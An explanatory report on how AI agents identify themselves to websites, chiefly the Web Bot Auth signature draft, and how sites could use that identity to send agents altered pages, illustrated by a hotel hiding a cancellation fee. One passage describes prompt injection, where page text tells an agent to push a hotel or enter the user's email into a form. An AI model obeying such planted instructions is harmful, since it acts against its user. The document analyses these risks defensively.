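# Verifiable identity for AI agents and the risk of targeted content manipulation

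## AI agents as website visitors

AI agents are programs that use a language model to fetch web pages or operate a browser on behalf of a user. For example, a user might ask ChatGPT or Claude to find a hotel. The agent reads the hotels' pages, reports what it found and in some cases makes the booking. The company that provides the agent, its vendor, can have it identify itself to every website it visits, either by a name in the request, which anyone could copy, or by a cryptographic signature that the website can verify. Websites have good reason to want this, because it lets them hold the vendor accountable for what its agents do. But identification also lets a website send the agent a different page from the one people get. The user is unlikely to notice, because they read the agent's answer rather than the page.

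### From request to page

To visit a website, the visitor's software (the client, usually a browser) connects to the site's server and sends a request containing the page's address and a set of headers. The headers are lines of text that list the user's preferred language, the file formats the client accepts, cookies from earlier visits, and the user-agent string, which the client supplies to identify itself. The server also receives the network address behind the request, which often shows whether the client is in a home or a data centre, and it can record technical details of the encrypted connection. A program on the server then assembles a response, which consists of a status code and, if the request succeeds, the page.

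The server doesn't have to send everyone the same page. Sites routinely send German text to a browser that requests German, or a compact layout to a phone. The code for this is a simple condition that sends one version if the request has certain properties and another if it doesn't. The same kind of condition is enough for a site to deceive some of its visitors.

Once a page has loaded in a real browser, its scripts can collect more data about the visitor. *A Whole New World* (2025), a paper on web pages that attack AI agents, lists installed fonts, screen resolution, plugins and language settings among the data. Their combination, called the browser fingerprint, can distinguish one visitor from another. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds the timing of requests and the visitor's behaviour on the page. An agent that only downloads a page reveals less. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested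 commercial AI search services in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* and found that none of the services read content that appears only after a page's scripts have run. A site presumably has to judge such visitors by the connection and the headers.

### Four kinds of automated visitor

Automated visitors come to a page for different reasons. A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, gathers pages in bulk to train future language models. A search crawler, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, builds an index that a search engine or an assistant later uses to answer questions. A fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User or Claude-User, is a vendor's server-side program that retrieves a page in response to a question a user has just asked. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists each of these bots separately, and a site can admit one and refuse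 another. A browser agent clicks, types and scrolls in a real browser, on the user's device or in the cloud. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browser agents book flights, shop and use a forum on a test site.

Here, "AI agent" means a fetcher or browser agent, which visits a site for a particular user at that moment. The term excludes crawlers, which visit when no particular user is waiting. Lee and Becker make the same distinction in *Your site, your rules* for customers of Cloudflare, whose network stands between visitors and more than a fifth of the web's domains. Their "Agent" category includes both chat fetchers and browser agents because they visit to complete a job and often have "a human waiting on the other end".

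The effect of false content depends on which kind of agent reads it. A training crawler collects it as one page among billions, and it may never appear in the model's output. A fetcher can pass it into a user's answer within seconds, and a browser agent can make a purchase based on it.

An altered page can mislead users whose own questions never caused a visit, because an AI service may answer them from a copy it fetched for someone else. Chen and colleagues planted unguessable codes in test pages, asked the services about the pages, and read the server logs to see which answers had caused a new visit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one user's question from a copy fetched for another. After a page changed, its old version could keep appearing in answers for anywhere from 30 minutes to a day or more.

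### How much of the traffic is automated

Cloudflare publishes the most widely quoted counts of machine traffic, and the machine share varies widely with which requests are counted. Machines made 57.4% of requests for HTML pages in the week to 5 June 2026, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported. They made 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also draws on Cloudflare's data. The shares probably differ because a person's browser also requests each page's images, stylesheets and scripts, most of which a bot can skip.

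Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write for Cloudflare in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than half of all internet traffic is now non-human. By the company's own numbers, this is true of requests for pages but not of requests in general. Page requests are the more useful count here, because pages are what a site would alter.

Both counts depend on which clients Cloudflare classifies as automated, so an agent that passes for a person is counted as a person. The classification also changes over time. On 24 September, the share of all requests rose by about two percentage points in several unrelated countries at once, which TechnologyChecker attributes to a probable change in classification.

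AI agents account for only a small part of the total. Of the AI crawling that Cloudflare sorts by purpose, 47.62% in the third quarter was for training, 38.86% served mixed purposes, 8.26% was for search, and 3.66% responded to a user's request. Traffic from browser agents is growing faster, from a lower base. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that the bot-detection firm DataDome counted 12.5 million requests from these agents in August and 58.2 million in September. A third of the September requests came from Muse, a personal agent from Meta that became fully available only on September 22. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, shopping carts, payments and forms, so some of these agents do more than read. Fortune (2026) cites a steeper increase from another security firm, HUMAN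 Security, which found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year. Both firms sell protection against bots, and a percentage that large mostly reflects how little of this traffic there was before.

### What a site can send an agent

The most harmless way for a site to treat AI agents differently is to send them a plain-text copy of the same facts. A language model has little use for menus, adverts and layout, and a shorter page takes less computation to process. Sites already do this, and Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* tracks how much smaller responses become when AI bots get Markdown, a simple text format, instead of HTML. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the practice general. In its design, an agent states in its headers who it is, whom it represents and what it intends, and sites publish a version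 for agents alongside the one for people. The user loses nothing as long as the two versions agree, but the agent cannot check this because it receives only one of them.

A site can also withhold content by refusing the request or by answering with status code 402, "payment required", which Cloudflare used in 2025 to build a scheme for charging crawlers. Refusal has become common. TechnologyChecker finds that 37.26% of crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026 ended in an error code in the 400 range, up from 14.39% a year earlier, although that range also includes requests for pages that do not exist. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and agents from pages with adverts on new domains. Lee and Becker defend this default by arguing that an advert is a sign that the owner meant a person to see the page.

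When a site refuses an agent, the user loses some information but is not misled, because the agent can report the refusal. Silently omitting a paragraph can mislead the user, because the page still returns a normal status code and looks complete.

Other responses are worse for the user. A site can state false facts to the agent, such as a rating it never earned or a refund policy it does not have. It can make the agent a worse offer without stating anything false, by quoting a higher price than a person would see or listing the most profitable rooms first. It can also attempt prompt injection by placing text in the page meant to make the agent follow the page author's instructions instead of the user's. The text might tell the agent to recommend this hotel regardless of what the user asked for, or to type the user's email address into a form.

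Cloaking means serving different content to different kinds of visitor in order to deceive one of them. Targeted content manipulation means altering a page for a recognised AI agent in order to change what the agent reports or does. Some cases fit only one definition. Hiding malicious software from security scanners is cloaking even when no AI agent is involved, and quoting agents a higher price that the site then honours is targeted manipulation even though the agents are told nothing false. Both definitions depend on the site's intent, which is hard to judge from outside. For example, a fee may be missing from the version an agent sees because the site deleted it deliberately or because it converted the page to plain text carelessly.

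Search engines faced this problem first. A site's search ranking depends on what the search engine's crawler finds there, and the big crawlers identify themselves by name, so a dishonest site could send the crawler a respectable page and send people something else. *A Whole New World* describes this practice, called cloaking, as a long-standing tool of manipulative search optimisation and phishing. The site sends the benign version to search crawlers and security bots and the malicious one to the people it is targeting, which helps it escape detection and stay online longer. Those people at least see the page, and may notice that it is not what the search result promised. Cloaking aimed at AI agents sends the malicious version to the automated visitor and reserves the benign one for people, who may never visit the page.

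### A hotel booking

Suppose a hotel charges €420 for three nights and keeps €150 if the guest cancels. Its website shows the cancellation fee to anyone who opens the page in an ordinary browser. But the owner has added one condition to the server's program that removes the line about the fee when the request comes from a recognised AI agent.

A user asks a browser agent to book three nights and mentions a one-in-five chance that the trip will fall through. When the agent requests the hotel's page, the server compares the network address, the headers and any signature with a list of known agents, finds a match and sends the shortened version, which omits the €150 cancellation fee. The agent has also looked at a second hotel, which charges €435 and lets guests cancel for free. The second hotel is the better choice, with an expected cost of €348 (four-fifths of 435) against €366 at the first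 (four-fifths of 420, plus a fifth of 150). But without the fee, the first hotel's expected cost appears to be only €336, so the agent books it and reports that there is no cancellation fee. The trip falls through, and the hotel keeps €150.

The user never saw the page. If they open it now and see the fee, they would naturally conclude that the agent overlooked it, and often they would be right. Chen and colleagues found several innocent ways for a line to go missing between a site and an answer: xAI's service reads only the first half-megabyte of a page, none of the services receive text loaded by scripts, and a stored copy may be older than the fee. Unless the agent or its vendor has kept the page exactly as the server sent it, nobody can tell whether the hotel was dishonest or the agent was careless. Even a saved copy shows only what the agent received, so proving that people were shown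 something else requires a second copy, from a visit that the site took for a person's.

### Accountability against exposure

The hotel's trick depends on recognizing agents. A site that has to guess which visitors are agents will sometimes send the altered page to a person, who may notice and complain, and will sometimes send the unaltered page to an agent. A signature removes most of the guesswork. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), an account of the draft standard for signing requests, describes the verified identity as a handle that the site can log, rate limit, allow or block. A site needs to do these things to hold a vendor responsible for an agent that overloads its servers or abuses its forms, but it can also use the same handle to send an agent the version of the page without the fee.

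There are four main positions on whether and how AI agents should identify themselves to websites. One is that they should declare themselves openly, because a website cannot hold anyone responsible for a visitor it cannot identify. Another is that they should appear as ordinary browsers, so that a site cannot send them a different page from the one it sends to people. A compromise is for agents to present an anonymous credential, a cryptographic token that proves a client is legitimate without revealing which company made the client. The fourth position is that agents should declare themselves openly, but that someone should also make undeclared visits as spot checks and compare the results with what the declared agent received.

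## How agents identify themselves to websites

An AI agent can identify itself by a name in its request, by the network address it connects from, or by a signature. These methods differ in how easy they are to fake and in how much a website learns from them.

### Names and network addresses

The user-agent string is the oldest and weakest way for an agent to identify itself. A fetcher such as ChatGPT-User puts its name in the User-Agent header, and the server compares the name with a list. Any scraper can send the same name, so a site that relies on it can admit impostors.

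Many genuine agents also can't be identified from the header. Browser agents often run inside Chrome and send Chrome's user-agent string. When Cloudflare proposed signed requests in May 2025, it attributed this to agents having no clear way to present themselves as semi-automated browsers. The HTTP specification discourages clients from using another client's name, and it allows sites to assume that a client doing so is requesting the pages made for that other client.

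A vendor can also publish the ranges of IP addresses from which its agents connect. These are harder to fake because an impostor who wrote a false address into the traffic would never receive the server's replies, which would go to the real holder of the address. A match shows that the request came through a machine on the vendor's list, but not that the vendor's agent sent it. Meunier (2025), in *Web bot auth Glossary*, points out that many vendors rent their addresses from cloud platforms. The platform and the vendor both list the same address, and little ties either list to the service running there. Another customer of the platform may share the address or be assigned it later. A vendor can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

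Address lists also go out of date. If a vendor adds servers before it updates the list, its real agents on those servers look like impostors. A browser agent on the user's own computer connects from the user's home IP address, which no vendor's list will cover.

Reverse DNS lets a site check an address without keeping a list. A reverse lookup turns an address into a name, such as fetcher-12.assistant.example. Whoever controls an address can register any name for it, even one on somebody else's domain, so the server then looks up the name and checks that it leads back to the same address. Only the domain's owner can set the result of this second lookup, so an impostor would need control of the vendor's DNS records or of a machine that the vendor has named. The method still fails for shared machines and home connections. Even so, Rijo reports that Google advises sites to keep address and reverse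 DNS checks as the default for its own agent and to use signatures as a supplement.

A vendor can identify its agents with a digital signature, which a website can check without having dealt with the vendor before. If the vendor used passwords, it would have to agree on one with every site its agents might visit.

### How a signed request works

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies the current version of Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major wrote the document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core technical standards. The protocol builds on RFC 9421, a general IETF standard from February 2024 for signing parts of web requests and responses.

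The vendor first generates a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file of public keys that it normally serves over an encrypted connection from a fixed path on its own domain. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

The agent then adds Signature-Agent, Signature-Input and Signature headers to each request. In the example below, an agent whose vendor owns assistant.example requests the rooms page of the hotel from the previous section. The table splits Signature-Input over several rows, shortens the long codes and leaves out the "https" prefix from the directory's address.

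| Part of the request | What it means |
|---|---|
| `GET /rooms` | The agent wants to read the page of rooms. |
| `Host: hotel.example` | The request is for this site. |
| `User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 Chrome/150.0` | The agent runs in Chrome. Anyone can send this text. |
| `Signature-Agent: sig="assistant.example"` | The public keys are in the directory on this domain. |
| `Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig")` | The signature covers the name of the site and the address of the directory. |
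| `created=1790000000` | The agent signed at 14:13:20 UTC on 21 September 2026. |
| `expires=1790000060` | The signature expires one minute later. |
| `keyid="poqkLG..."` | This code, computed from the public key, shows which key to use. |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The signature is for this protocol and no other purpose. |
| `Signature: sig=:jdq0Sq...:` | This is the signature itself. |

The signature does not cover the whole request. The agent writes a short text containing the site's name, the directory's address, the two times, the key identifier and the tag, and signs that text with the private key. To verify the signature, the server takes four steps:

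1. It reads the directory's address from Signature-Agent and fetches the public keys, unless it already has a current copy.
2. It selects the key that matches the key identifier.
3. It rebuilds the short text from the request it received and checks the signature against that text with the public key.
4. It checks the times and the tag.

If every check succeeds, the server can attribute the request to the directory at assistant.example. In most deployments, a proxy in front of the site, such as Cloudflare's, runs these checks.

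The server has to record which directory each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on its own domain and sends a request that correctly names that domain as the directory, so the server stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but names assistant.example as the directory. A server that searched its stored keys by identifier alone would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to assistant.example. The vendor that runs assistant.example could not detect this, because the server would never contact its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the directory address and the key as a pair.

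Jonathan Hoyland raised a related worry at a working-group meeting in November 2025, that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes published by the IETF (2025). Under the current draft, a copied public key is of little use because the signed text names the directory, and only the holder of the private key can sign a text that names a different one.

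### Copied and stolen signatures

Suppose the hotel saves the agent's request and sends it to bank.example to impersonate the agent. The bank's server rebuilds the short text with "bank.example" where the agent had signed "hotel.example", so the signature check fails. The hotel cannot sign a corrected text without the agent's private key. It could leave "hotel.example" in the Host header, but then it would be requesting a site that the bank does not run.

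The protection is much weaker within the hotel's own site. The signature in the table does not cover the page, the type of request or any data sent with it. Until the signature expires, anyone who obtains the headers could attach them to a different request to hotel.example, such as a booking. Encryption hides the headers from outsiders, but the hotel, its proxies and anyone who can read their logs may still see them.

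An agent can limit which requests a signature is valid for by signing the page's path, the type of request and a digest of the data (a short code computed from it). Meunier and Major encourage but do not require the first two, and leave the digest to agents that need it. They recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. According to Rijo, Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check whether a signature has been used before.

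Patton (2025) told an IETF mailing list that he and Hoyland, two of Cloudflare's own engineers, were concerned that the signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. The current draft does not require this.

A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign new requests to any site. The protocol has no way to revoke a key immediately, so the vendor can only remove it from the directory and wait for servers to refresh their copies. In the draft's sample directory, a server may keep its copy for 24 hours, so a stolen key could keep working for that long after the vendor removes it.

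### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signer held a private key whose public half appears at a particular web address. It is often taken as proof of who operates the agent, but Meunier and Major write that the signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". To identify the operator, the site also has to know who controls that address. A site that knows a domain belongs to OpenAI can hold OpenAI responsible for requests signed with the domain's keys. When the domain is unfamiliar, the site can tell only whether the visitor is the same party as last time.

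A spammer can therefore register a domain, sign every request correctly and move to a new domain the next day. The draft is not designed to prevent this, since its purpose is to let websites recognise honest clients. As an additional check, Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified.

The signer may also be an intermediary. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that, for agents directed by users, the signature comes from the infrastructure or remote browsing platform that the agent runs on. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, for example, signs its browser traffic with a key for the whole service. A website can recognise the service but cannot use the signature to tell the service's customers apart. Amazon plans to introduce separate keys for them. The draft allows an agent and a remote browser each to sign the same request. The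 browser's signature shows that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised it to do so.

The signature also does not show whether a person asked for the visit, what they wanted, or whether the agent will behave well. An agent can add a signed header stating its intent, but the signature shows only that the agent made the statement, not that it is true.

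Most web requests, including those from people's browsers, are unsigned, so a site cannot infer from a missing signature that a visitor is human, automated or hiding something.

### What the agent gets in return

The vendor gains some protection against impostors, and its agents may get better access, but the website makes no commitment about the page it will send them. The encrypted connection lets the agent verify that it has reached hotel.example and that nobody altered the page on the way. From the connection alone, the agent cannot tell whether hotel.example sends the same page to people, or prove to anyone else what the hotel sent.

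Meunier and Major let each site decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests. Their list of uses for the protocol includes "Providing different content to bots". A site can do this just by recognising the address of the agent's key directory. *WG Action*, the IETF notice announcing the working group, also gives different levels of service for automated and other traffic as a reason for the work. The intended differences are probably harmless, such as a plain-text page for agents, but the protocol doesn't limit sites to those.

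Signatures could also give the agent some evidence. RFC 9421 lets servers sign their responses, and Meunier and Major recommend that vendors sign the responses containing their key directories. Those signatures cover a digest of the file, so verification fails if anyone changes its contents. A hotel could sign its pages in the same way. The user who lost €150 would then have proof that the hotel sent the agent a page that didn't mention the fee, but no proof of what it showed people. However, Web Bot Auth does not require sites to sign their pages, and a dishonest hotel has no reason to do so voluntarily.

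### Status of the standard

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025, and the IETF approved a charter for the working group that October. At the group's meeting in Montreal in November, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the documents and asked for the problem and its use cases to be defined first. Campbell also suggested mutual TLS as a less demanding method, in which the client proves its identity with a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection and so does not have to sign each request. Cloudflare had proposed a version of this alongside signatures but prioritized signatures, partly because changing how sites handle encrypted connections had proved harder than changing how they handle headers.

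The working group adopted the signature draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). By then, Rijo notes, the group had gone about ten months without documents of its own, while companies used the protocol in production. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which must still pass the IETF's wider review before it can become a standard. The first working-group version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

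The protocol's Signature-Agent field used to hold a single address and now holds a labelled list, although some deployments still send the old form. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, proposes registries for finding signing agents and a common format for describing them. The protocol does not yet cover delegation, which would let an agent show that someone had authorised it to act for them, but Meunier and Major expect another document to do so.

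### Identifying the user as well

A vendor's signature makes all the users of its agent look alike to a website. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. Its example is a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices that one of the clients is using Ezra to guess passwords, it can only ban her, which also locks out the other three.

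Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, have proposed four levels at which a site could identify the user behind an agent (Biometric Update, *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*). At the "nothing" level, the site can judge only the agent. A "session" identifier links the requests an agent instance makes during one session. An "account" identifier stays the same across sessions. A "unique" identifier, meant for high-risk actions, is the same for a person everywhere, and could be a government ID or a credential proving that the holder is human. A site would choose the level according to the risk.

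Cloudflare's Hashed User ID already identifies individual accounts. Cloudflare introduced it as an identifier made separately for each domain by hashing the username, which means turning the name into a code that is always the same for the same input. In November 2026, Rijo reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that sites could use the ID to act against one account behind a shared agent. If one of Ezra's clients was guessing passwords, a bank could block that client and still let the others in.

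Cloudflare derives this code from the user's account on the site, and the agent does not send or sign it. The code therefore can't identify anyone without an account there. Because it is specific to a domain, two sites should not be able to use it to match their records of the same person. The code adds little to a site's ability to single someone out, since a site with logins can already tell its accounts apart, but it does let the site apply a firewall rule to one account.

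A name that works across sites reveals more. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced cloudflare.pay, an optional name that lets merchants see whose account an agent is acting for. Fortune (2026) describes it as a permanent web address that a user can assign to several agents and keep pseudonymous. Sites could still link visits made under the same pseudonym. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* reports that the name is built on Web Bot Auth. Merchants can refuse to deal with agents that don't use one.

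Payment networks have built their own systems on the same protocol. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, the agents register with a payment network, and companies such as Cloudflare then verify their traffic with Web Bot Auth. Registration identifies the agent rather than the shopper, but it suggests that the visitor may be about to buy something, which a merchant could use to decide what to offer. At checkout the merchant usually needs payment and delivery details, which often identify the buyer.

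"Know Your Agent" schemes are named after banks' "know your customer" checks. In general, a third party vouches for an agent and, in some versions, for the person or company behind it. The IETF's records for its group on OAuth, a standard for delegating access to accounts, list a July 2026 presentation on use cases and gaps for one such technology, KYAPay. How precisely such a scheme could identify a visitor depends on what the credential contains. If it carried only the agent's name, it would reveal about as much as a vendor's signature. A lasting customer number would let every site that received it recognise the same person.

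The table compares what a site could single out with each identifier, assuming it knows nothing else about the visitor.

| Identifier | Whom the site can single out |
|---|---|
| User-agent string | Everyone using the named agent, plus anyone who copies the name |
| IP range or reverse DNS | Everyone whose traffic comes through the vendor's listed or named machines |
| Web Bot Auth | Usually everyone using one vendor's agent or one browsing platform |
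| Visa's or Mastercard's scheme | Users of a registered shopping agent, and often the individual buyer at checkout |
| Session identifier | One agent instance during one session |
| Hashed User ID | One account on one site |
| cloudflare.pay name | One person or organisation, on every site that receives the name |
| "Unique" identifier | One person, on every site that receives it |

Web Bot Auth could identify individual users if a vendor gave each one a separate key or directory. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. They suggest keys that represent a company or role instead, but the protocol cannot enforce this. The IETF (2026) working group is considering anonymous authentication as a separate proposal.

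Finer identification would also make manipulation harder to detect. If the hotel recognises only the agent's vendor, it has to hide the cancellation fee from everyone who uses that agent, and any of them might notice. If it recognises individual guests, it can hide the fee from only those who often cancel.

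## The case for agents declaring who they are

Many website operators want agents to identify themselves, and so do some of the companies that run the agents. In July 2025, speakers from the BBC, the hosting company Vercel, Google and OpenAI explained their reasons at the Madrid meeting that preceded the Web Bot Auth working group. When the chairs asked whether the IETF was the right place for the work, 120 people said yes and one said no, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025).

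### Limiting one operator at a time

Chris Needham of the BBC told the meeting that bots make 23% of requests to bbc.com, even though the site uses robots.txt, a file in which site owners ask bots to stay away from some or all pages. The BBC serves bots between 10 million and 100 million pages a day. It tries to tell the bots apart, but few have published network addresses.

Sites with this problem usually block IP addresses. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) points out that this also blocks anyone else who uses the address, then or later, and that a client blocked by mistake cannot find out why. With signatures, a site can act against one operator instead. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) suggests admitting everyone by default and limiting or contacting any operator that sends too many requests. It proposes that each operator publish a card with a contact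 address, its expected request rate, and the purpose of its visits.

A site can slow a visitor down without knowing who it is. Nottingham accepts this for bots that overload servers, since the site only has to respond to their behaviour. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, Alissa Cooper asked at the Montreal meeting in November 2025 whether sites cared about a bot's identity at all or were using it as a proxy for behaviour, and she thought identity was a poor proxy.

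When an agent declares its identity, a site can contact the operator and set a limit that still applies if the operator changes network address. If an agent keeps submitting a hotel's booking form by mistake, the hotel may prefer that the vendor fix the fault. But operators write their own agent cards, so the contact address may be useless. And if one key covers a whole browsing platform, banning that operator shuts out all the platform's customers.

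### Keeping impostors out

Sites trust some bots more than others, which gives scrapers a reason to impersonate the trusted ones. A site that blocks a bot's name because of an impostor also blocks the real bot. In Madrid, Vercel's Casey Gowrie gave the example of bots that pose as Google's crawler, and a Google representative said the company did not want other bots to damage its crawler's reputation.

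Signatures deal with this problem well, but a site can reject unsigned requests under a vendor's name only if it knows that the vendor's real agents always sign. An OpenAI engineer told Cloudflare in 2025 that OpenAI signed all requests from Operator, its browser agent, so a site could treat an unsigned request under Operator's name as fake. Google tells sites to use signatures only to supplement address checks, so an unsigned request under its agent's name may be real.

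A vendor's customers can still misuse its name. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity. A spammer who rents a browser from a trusted platform would have the platform's signature on every request.

### Finding who is responsible

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that when an AI system causes harm, an investigator may not know whom to investigate. The law does not treat an agent as a person, so anyone seeking compensation has to find a human or a company. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding", which means checking a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry.

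The proposed agent ID would describe one instance of an agent, meaning the copy that works for a particular user with its own memory and tools. A Web Bot Auth signature, by contrast, usually identifies only a vendor or platform. The ID could include certificates stating what data the agent collects, which tools it can use and how much it may do without approval.

Chan and colleagues expect identity binding to discourage misuse and to make businesses more willing to deal with agents, much as identity checks on drivers reassure people who use ride-hailing apps. It could also provide evidence that an agent entered a contract on behalf of a particular person. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it only to authorised parties, for example in a legal case.

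Participants in a workshop described by AI Frontiers designed a similar system around "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers". In such schemes, an agent generally gives each site a different code, and every code can lead back to the same responsible person. Sites therefore can't match their records by comparing codes, but a code that stays the same between visits would still let one hotel recognise a returning guest and decide what to show them. According to the same article, agents can split, merge or copy themselves exactly, so an ID system has to track which agent came from which.

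### Tracing a break-in

Suppose an agent using a rented cloud browser guesses a staff password, enters a hotel's booking system and copies the guest records. Without a signature, the hotel's log contains the time, Chrome's user-agent string and a cloud provider's IP address. The hotel has to ask the provider which customer was using the address, then ask that customer, a browsing platform, which of its own customers was using the browser. Either company may refuse to answer without a court order.

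With a signature, the hotel can identify the browsing platform from the log and skip the cloud provider. That could save a lot of time if the provider is slow or uncooperative. But the hotel still needs the platform's records to find the customer, unless the platform gives each customer a separate key, as Amazon plans to do. If that customer is a company with many users, the hotel has to ask the company which user was responsible.

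This assumes that the agent's requests are signed. Cloudflare's sample code signs them in a Chrome extension. An agent that could also run its own programs might send unsigned requests from outside the browser, and the hotel would have to rely on the IP address again.

A signature may also be weak evidence if it covers only the site's name and not the page or the data, because the platform can argue that someone copied it from a harmless request and attached it to the break-in. *AGTP-IDENTIFIERS* (2026), an IETF proposal by individual contributors, cites disputes in which an operator denies its agent's actions as one reason to keep better records. Signing the whole request, which Web Bot Auth leaves optional, would make such a denial much harder to defend.

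### Different rules for different purposes

The BBC also wants to know why a bot is visiting. Needham said the BBC could then set different licensing terms for different uses, such as training a model or answering a user's question. Cloudflare announced a separate category for signed agents in August 2025, so that sites could set rules for agents that plan trips or make purchases without applying the same rules to crawlers. Meunier and Major advise a vendor with two agents to give each its own key and directory if it wants sites to distinguish them.

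Users might benefit too. Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent send a token linked to the user's existing credentials. A newspaper could then let the agent read articles the user has already paid for, without learning who the user is.

A site still has to take the vendor's word for the purpose. If a vendor fetched a page to answer a question and later used it for training, the signature would not reveal this. There is also no agreed list of purposes to declare, because the charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* puts such a list outside the working group's scope. A signed statement of purpose is probably most useful when the site and the vendor have a contract, because the site can use it as evidence if the vendor breaks the terms.

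### Proving that a site meant to deceive

Declared identity could also make it easier to prove that a site deceived an agent on purpose. If a hotel's site has to guess which visitors are agents, the owner can blame a missing cancellation fee on a faulty bot filter that sent a simplified page. That excuse is much less convincing if the server has a rule that removes the fee whenever a request carries a particular vendor's signature.

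A signature also allows a simple experiment. The vendor sends the same request from the same machine ten times, five with a signature and five without, in random order. Suppose the fee is missing from all five pages requested with a signature and from none of the others. If signing made no difference, the chance that five pages without the fee would match the five signed requests exactly would be 1 in 252.

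The result would be good evidence that the site reacts to signatures, but not that it intends to deceive. The site may send all signed agents a plain-text page and lose the cancellation fee in the conversion. It may also have a commercial reason to withhold information, and Nottingham reports that some sites do not want bots to see their prices. A rule on the hotel's server that removed only the cancellation fee would be much stronger evidence, but an outsider would probably need a court order to see it. The experiment also requires unsigned visits, so a vendor that always declares its agents can't run it.

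### Bad actors will not sign

Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers for AI agents, promotes the signature as a passport that lets it assert its customers' good intentions. This claims too much, because a malicious operator can sign its requests too, or leave them unsigned.

Supporters accept that signatures don't directly stop malicious bots. Cloudflare still blocks those by other means, and the working group's charter excludes methods for detecting bots that don't take part. Signatures can help indirectly, because once a site has recognised the honest agents, it has fewer unknown visitors to examine.

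But this also disadvantages honest visitors who don't sign, because sites are free to treat them worse. Vercel told the Madrid meeting that its bot protection automatically blocks bots it can't verify by either a signature or an older method. As more honest agents sign, sites will have less to lose by blocking the rest.

In Montreal, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, that is meant to check the prices an anonymous person would see but has to identify itself. Samuel Schlesinger found the example very compelling and said it would be a bad outcome if the protocol let sites block such a bot. The objection is serious because such a check works only if the site doesn't recognise the visitor.

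### Registries as gatekeepers

Critics also worry about who decides which signatures websites will trust. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. To get on Cloudflare's list of trusted bots and agents, an operator must apply, follow the company's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes operators whose traffic stops. Nemethi accepts that this vetting helps Cloudflare's customers, but argues that it disadvantages new and specialised agents and makes one company the judge of who can be trusted. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, also criticises the company's plan for an index of approved agents.

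However, nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to use the protocol. An operator can publish its keys on any domain, and any site can check them. Two months after Nemethi's article, Cloudflare proposed a common format for registries, which are text files listing the addresses of key directories. Anyone can compile a registry and share it, even as an email attachment, and a site can use several at once. The working group's charter also commits it to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks".

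This addresses the worry about who can sign, but not about which agents websites will admit. A small hotel is unlikely to compare registries and will probably keep the default settings of the company that protects its site. Cloudflare's defaults alone affect a large part of the web. A new agent blocked by those defaults may also struggle to build up the traffic it needs to get on the list.

Even a choice of registries might not prevent concentration. Nottingham, who works for Cloudflare, acknowledged in Montreal that reputations could favour established bots because they build up over time. Gillmor feared that the protocol would mainly give well-resourced providers a fast lane. John Levine compared the problem to email, where systems for judging senders' reputations are still imperfect after three decades.

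### What supporters have to concede

Web Bot Auth makes agents accountable to websites, but not the reverse. Supporters therefore have to concede that a dishonest site can use the signatures to choose which agents to target, and that the protocol offers no defence against this.

Nottingham writes that a site might give extra information to a bot it trusts, and remove or change information for one it doesn't. Current practice is hard to establish, but he thinks anecdotal evidence suggests that removing or changing information is more common. He expects such changes to be controversial when the bot's operator hasn't agreed to them. Some people defend a site's right to say different things to different audiences, while others worry about the lack of transparency, especially when the site is powerful.

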